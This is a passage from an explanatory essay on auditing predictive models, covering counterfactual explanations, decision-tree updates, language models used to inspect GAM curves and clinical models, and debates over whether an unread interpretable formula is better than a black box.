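An auditor can learn the relative weights of a linear model from one case if the explanation is the most similar case that would get the opposite decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants when 3a + 4b is at least 25 and ignores a third input, c. The lender refuses an applicant with a = 0, b = 0 and c = 7, and the nearest approved case is a = 3, b = 4 and c = 7. The shortest route to approval changes each input in proportion to its weight, so the auditor learns that c has no weight and that the weights of a and b are in the ratio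 3 to 4.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path that the case followed. If the input isn't on that path, the auditor changes one of the answers to reach another branch, and continues until the input appears. Yadav and colleagues ran this procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees. These are the results for the deepest tree from each dataset:

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
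|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The input appeared in every one of these trees, so the auditor could stop after finding it. Confirming that a tree never uses an input takes much longer, because the auditor has to check every branch. Finding the input on a path doesn't prove that it affects the decision, since some tests make no difference to the result. The auditor should also change the input and see whether the decision changes.

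The method assumes that the owner answers truthfully. If the owner uses the same substitute model to answer every question, the auditor can't detect it, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. A truthful explanation can still mislead if the owner pads it with irrelevant conditions, as the method of Zhong and colleagues does. Because good explanations let the auditor reconstruct part of the model, an owner who wants secrecy has a reason not to provide them.

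### Checking a model again after an update

An inspection can soon go out of date. If a hospital retrains a decision tree on new patients, the new tree may share almost nothing with the one its doctors approved. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, propose a training method that minimizes

wrong predictions + α × (nodes in the tree) + β × (new nodes)

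At each split, the program either keeps the old question or grows a new branch in its place. Everything below a changed question counts as new, because different people now reach it. With the suggested settings of α = 5 and β = 1, the program penalizes an additional node as much as six wrong predictions, and a replaced node as much as one. In a small example with flower measurements, the program kept nodes 1 and 2 and changed nodes 3, 4 and 5, so a reviewer could concentrate on those three.

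In tests on six large datasets, the updated trees were a fraction of a percentage point less accurate than fully retrained ones. Simmons and colleagues measured how similar the old and new trees were but not how much time people saved. A reviewer can't safely skip every unchanged node. When the Münster hospital changed its blood-clotting test, a split based on the old results could have stayed the same but been wrong for new patients.

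### Language models that read curves

A solver can show that a curve falls, but not whether a doctor would find the fall strange. In 2023 Lengerich and colleagues gave language models GAM curves and had them look for surprising patterns in health-care data. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested the approach with GPT-4 in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*. They converted each curve into a list of numbers and asked about one curve at a time. The whole pneumonia GAM was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, but each curve fitted easily.

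GPT-4 correctly read 64 of 75 values and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. If an inspector wanted every curve to be monotone, GPT-4 would have caught 41 of the 50 violations (82%) and wrongly flagged one of the 12 monotone curves (about 8%). Most of the violations it missed were very slight. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly, and today's models are far more capable than either. An ordinary program can do all three tasks exactly, so language models are more useful for judging whether a pattern makes sense.

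GPT-4 did this well for creatinine in the pneumonia model. It described the fall in predicted risk at high levels as counterintuitive and suggested that there were few such patients or that they had received more aggressive treatment. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

Bordt and colleagues also altered models to test whether GPT-4 would describe the curves it was given or repeat what it had learned in training. When they swapped men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic, GPT-4 described the swapped version correctly and called the result counterintuitive. When they turned every curve in a well-known flower model upside down, it again described the altered curves, but in the quoted answer it recommended only further validation and did not object to the reversed pattern. GPT-4 can therefore describe a model accurately without warning that its patterns are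 implausible.

### An AI auditor that only asks questions

Newer language models can examine a predictive model without seeing its formula. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which a language model submitted cases to 24 models with planted flaws. The language model found the flaw in 96% of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. All three runs on each model agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 models, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 79% to almost 100%.

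A script that the researchers wrote for the purpose also found nearly every flaw, which suggests that a language model is most useful when nobody knows in advance which kinds of flaw to test for. The method worked on four kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks. For the two networks where the researchers also gave it the weights, this helped little.

The language model was much less reliable as a guide to medicine. Only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it proposed held in later patients, though this was twice the rate for randomly chosen pairs. The failure rate doesn't measure how often the language model would falsely report a fault, because the language model can correctly describe a relationship in the inspected model that doesn't hold for new patients.

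No one seems to have published comparable detection rates for AI agents that check scoring software against its published formula, or that review a whole decision system, including its instructions to staff. Those checks would have mattered most for OxRec and DUO.

The Münster team could read its whole model in an afternoon, but neural networks have far too many parts for people to read, so researchers also use language models to label those parts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They tested how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activity from its label. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger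 and colleagues found high error rates even among the labels with the most confident scores.

### What people still have to do

Someone has to think of the rules that the software checks. If the probation service had required that a person who had served a year in prison never score lower than an otherwise identical person who hadn't been to prison, a simple test would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. At DUO, nobody could have written a rule about students' origin for a solver to check, because origin wasn't an input.

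People also have to supply the context. GPT-4's two explanations for the creatinine curve require different responses. If few patients had high levels, the hospital needs more data, but if those patients received better treatment, it needs to correct the curve, as with asthma. To tell which explanation is right, the hospital needs treatment records, which the curve doesn't contain.

The checking software needs checking too. Kumar warns that leaving out a boosted model's starting value, which is stored separately from the trees, shifts every score. Rounding differences can also make the solver's version disagree with the original, so he ran every counterexample through the original model to confirm it. A proof is harder to confirm, because if the analyst has translated the model incorrectly, the solver may prove that a different model obeys the rule. An organization that uses a language model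 as the inspector can test it by planting a few faults and counting how many it finds, as the 2026 researchers did.

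## Is an interpretable model that nobody reads better than a black box?

Suppose a hospital can choose between a short formula and a neural network that give every patient the same score, and nobody examines either one, whether by reading it or by using software to check it. The choice doesn't affect any patient's treatment. The formula is better only if someone may want to read it later, if its developers took more care because someone might read it, or if patients have a right to a readable rule whether or not they read it. It could also be worse, if the hospital skips other checks because the formula looks simple.

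The claim that people have a right to a readable rule is a moral one, so no experiment can settle it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, consider a version based on dignity and autonomy and conclude that it can't fully address people's concerns about automated decisions. The other claims are largely empirical.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

In practice the two models would rarely give identical scores. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, though many people assume the neural network would be more accurate. To illustrate the myth, she cites a chart by DARPA, the US defense research agency, that shows a smooth trade-off between the two. The chart's axes have no units, and it isn't based on data. Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful inputs, such as age and number of prior arrests. She writes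 that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once analysts have prepared it carefully.

She also argues that interpretability can increase accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting its results, correcting the data and fitting the models again. Its most accurate models were sparse. But this gain came from reading the models, so a team that fitted a sparse model without looking at it would have missed it.

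Other comparisons are mixed. The pneumonia GAM was about as accurate as more complex models, but Krishnamoorthy's small models were usually less accurate than gradient boosting. Rudin suggests requiring any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task, which would provide evidence case by case. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but considers this better than using a flawed model when the stakes are high. An organization that never looks for the flaws does the extra work but loses much of the benefit.

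### The cost of a later investigation

The best reason to prefer an unread formula to a black box is that someone may need to read it one day. During the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model from BreezoMeter rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out why. If the company had published a readable model, outsiders could have started looking for the cause immediately.

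Reading the code can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a program should add up the weights of ten yes-or-no inputs. A tester who reads the code and confirms that it only adds needs 11 cases: one with every input set to no, which gives the starting value, and ten with a different single input set to yes. These determine the results for the other 1,013 combinations. A tester who can't see the code has to run all 1,024, because the program might treat one combination differently. With 20 inputs, the first tester needs 21 cases and the second needs more than a million.

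Kroll, Huey and colleagues make the same point more generally in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Someone who can see inside a program can run every test an outsider can, and can also tell which tests are worth running.

A model is quick to inspect only if it is simple and the people inspecting it have access to it. The Münster team could read its own model in an afternoon, but lawyers had to sue to see Idaho's budget formula, even though it was a plain sum.

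Researchers can also find faults in black boxes. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, who noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable" on X-ray images, which describes the equipment rather than the illness. She thinks nobody could have missed this in an interpretable model, but the researchers found it without one. Kroll goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

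### Who would use the formula?

Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people affected by a decision may need to know how an organization reached it before they can appeal. Reinhart (2019) argues in *Interpretable and explainable models* that people can challenge a clear rule when part of it is obviously wrong or biased, but cannot challenge an inscrutable algorithm this way, even an accurate one.

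The campaign against the kidney multiplier supports this argument, but few people could run such a challenge alone. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, many people miscalculated even a short weighted sum. Kroll and colleagues add that individual appeals can't uncover every kind of fault, because people have little reason to report an error in their own favor and nobody can detect discrimination from a single case. A readable formula is therefore most useful to lawyers, journalists and campaigners who act for many people, and it remains available to them even if nobody has read it for years.

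An interpretable model is also available to people who want to cheat. Kroll and colleagues point out that if a tax agency reveals which signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats can avoid them. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since anything that raises a credit score should also make the borrower more creditworthy. But *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a counterexample from FICO, a US credit-scoring company that uses logistic regression. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without changing their spending.

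Developers might take more care if they know someone could check their work. The closest evidence is Nieuwenhuizen's finding that Dutch civil servants thought harder about their algorithms when they had to fill in a register entry. But the entry required them to write down a purpose and a legal basis, whereas publishing a formula doesn't require anyone to reconsider it. The probation service knew the OxRec formula was public and still didn't check its software against it.

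Openness could even make developers less honest. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency leads people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. For example, a developer might drop a useful input because it would be hard to defend in a newspaper. Dropping it could make the model less accurate but could also protect people from an unfair criterion.

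### False assurance

*Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency. Two of them are that exposing a problem changes nothing if the people responsible can ignore it, and that individuals are left to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system, including the people who run it, and not only the algorithm. At DUO, this would have led an investigator to the caseworkers' instructions, which were not part of the points rule.

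Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people only the illusion of a remedy. Online privacy notices are a familiar example, because a company can point out that its customers agreed to the terms, although hardly any of them read them. A published formula can serve the same purpose, as when the Dutch minister cited OxRec's published papers in answer to a question about its source code.

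False assurance does the most damage if it leads people to do fewer other checks, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In the experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, practitioners with ready-made plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers were less accurate. Some of the researchers and practitioners surveyed for *Position* cited interpretability itself as evidence that an explanation was correct. However, Arshi and colleagues found that researchers later validated clinical models about four times as often if the original article had published them in a usable form. These findings could all be true, because a readable model may make its owners complacent but also be easier for outsiders to test.

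People can also place too much faith in software they can't read. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine that went into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A software bug let it deliver unsafe doses, causing six accidents and three deaths. Engineers and operators were so confident in the machine that they didn't recognize the problem even after several accidents.

### Can testing replace reading?

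Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If so, they should consider every way of achieving that goal. Amsterdam's experience supports her point about discrimination, since the city found its model's bias by comparing error rates between groups.

Krishnan also doubts that describing a model's workings justifies its output. According to Pedeferri's summary of her paper (2021), she compares this to asking people why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. A points rule is closer to a reason than a description of neurons is, but the comparison still applies to DUO. The factor of 1.2 showed how a vocational student got a high score, but not why the agency should suspect vocational students.

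*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interacting with a black box is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. This may be true, but people can trust a model that is wrong. Dutch probation officers used OxRec for years without discovering its errors.

Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes is better than reading the model. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people already judge machine learning this way, implicitly adopting reliabilism, the theory that a belief is warranted if a reliable process produced it. Lipton notes that if trusting a model only means being confident that it performs well, then enough accuracy justifies trust and interpretability adds nothing. But he adds that an employer also wants hiring decisions to be ethical and legal, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

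Some models have no outcome to test against. In Arkansas, no later event could show how many hours of help Tammy Dobbs should have received, so nobody could calculate an error rate. In other cases the outcomes are misleading, as they were for pneumonia patients with asthma.

Tests can also miss rare cases. If a faulty weight affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999^1000). Even if the sample includes two or three, their outcomes will provide very little evidence about the weight. Someone reading the formula sees the weight no matter how few patients it affects.

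Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it may prevent a model from working on new patients or lead doctors and models to make worse decisions together. Testing the model at other hospitals can directly address the concern about new patients. For joint decisions, a formula that the doctor never looks at helps no more than a neural network.

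Kroll and colleagues also deny that outsiders' tests are enough, and call black-box evaluation the least powerful method available. But they have little faith in just reading the code. Their main example is Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt connections. It came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* adds that thousands of expert computer scientists regularly worked with that code. Finding such a mistake in a large program is much harder than checking ten weights, so Heartbleed is better evidence about reading software than about reading formulas.

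Kroll and colleagues want developers to design software from the start so that its behavior can be proved. For example, an agency could publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that would expose any later change to its rule. The agency could then show that it had applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. For OxRec, this would have proved only that the service ran the same faulty code in every case. Kroll and colleagues also recommend verifying that software meets an exact specification. Checking OxRec's code against the published formula in this way would have exposed the errors.

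### Rules that make no intuitive sense

Selbst and Barocas separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for people to follow, like the millions of decision points in the Durham police's random forest. A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't explain why they work. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Few people would know whether to object to that rule, even though anyone could read it.

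People find it harder to judge a rule they have no intuition about than one that contradicts what they expect. Doctors objected to the asthma rule because they already believed the opposite, but they would have had no such belief about breakfast fruit. Selbst and Barocas argue that people can use intuition to recognize obviously good and bad rules but not to judge strange ones, and that machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns nobody would have imagined. Insisting that every rule look sensible would mean discarding some of those patterns.

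They recommend documenting how developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced. Such records could have shown that DUO lacked good evidence for its education factor, or that Idaho had discarded most of its data. Developers can document a neural network just as well, so this remedy reduces the advantage of a simple formula. Documentation also needs the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman describe, because it too can go unread.

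### How likely does reading have to be?

Suppose a model has a fault that testing it on outcomes would reveal half the time. If the owner has an 80% chance of testing a black box, the chance of finding the fault is 40%. If a readable formula reassures the owner, who then has only a 60% chance of testing it, the chance of finding the fault falls to 30%.

Reading can make up the difference. Suppose a reader has a 63% chance of finding the fault, like Panko's students with their spreadsheet, and that reading and testing succeed independently. If r is the probability that someone reads the formula, the chance of finding the fault is

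1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.63r)

where 0.7 is the chance that testing doesn't find it. If the owner tests the formula as often as a black box, 0.6 replaces 0.7.

| Chance that someone reads the formula | Fault found, if the owner tests less | Fault found, if the owner tests as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% | 44% |
| 25% | 41% | 49% |
| 50% | 52% | 59% |
| 100% | 74% | 78% |

The black box stays at 40%. If the owner tests less, the formula does better only when the chance that someone reads it is above about 23%. If the owner tests just as often, the formula is never worse, and even a small chance that someone reads it makes it better.
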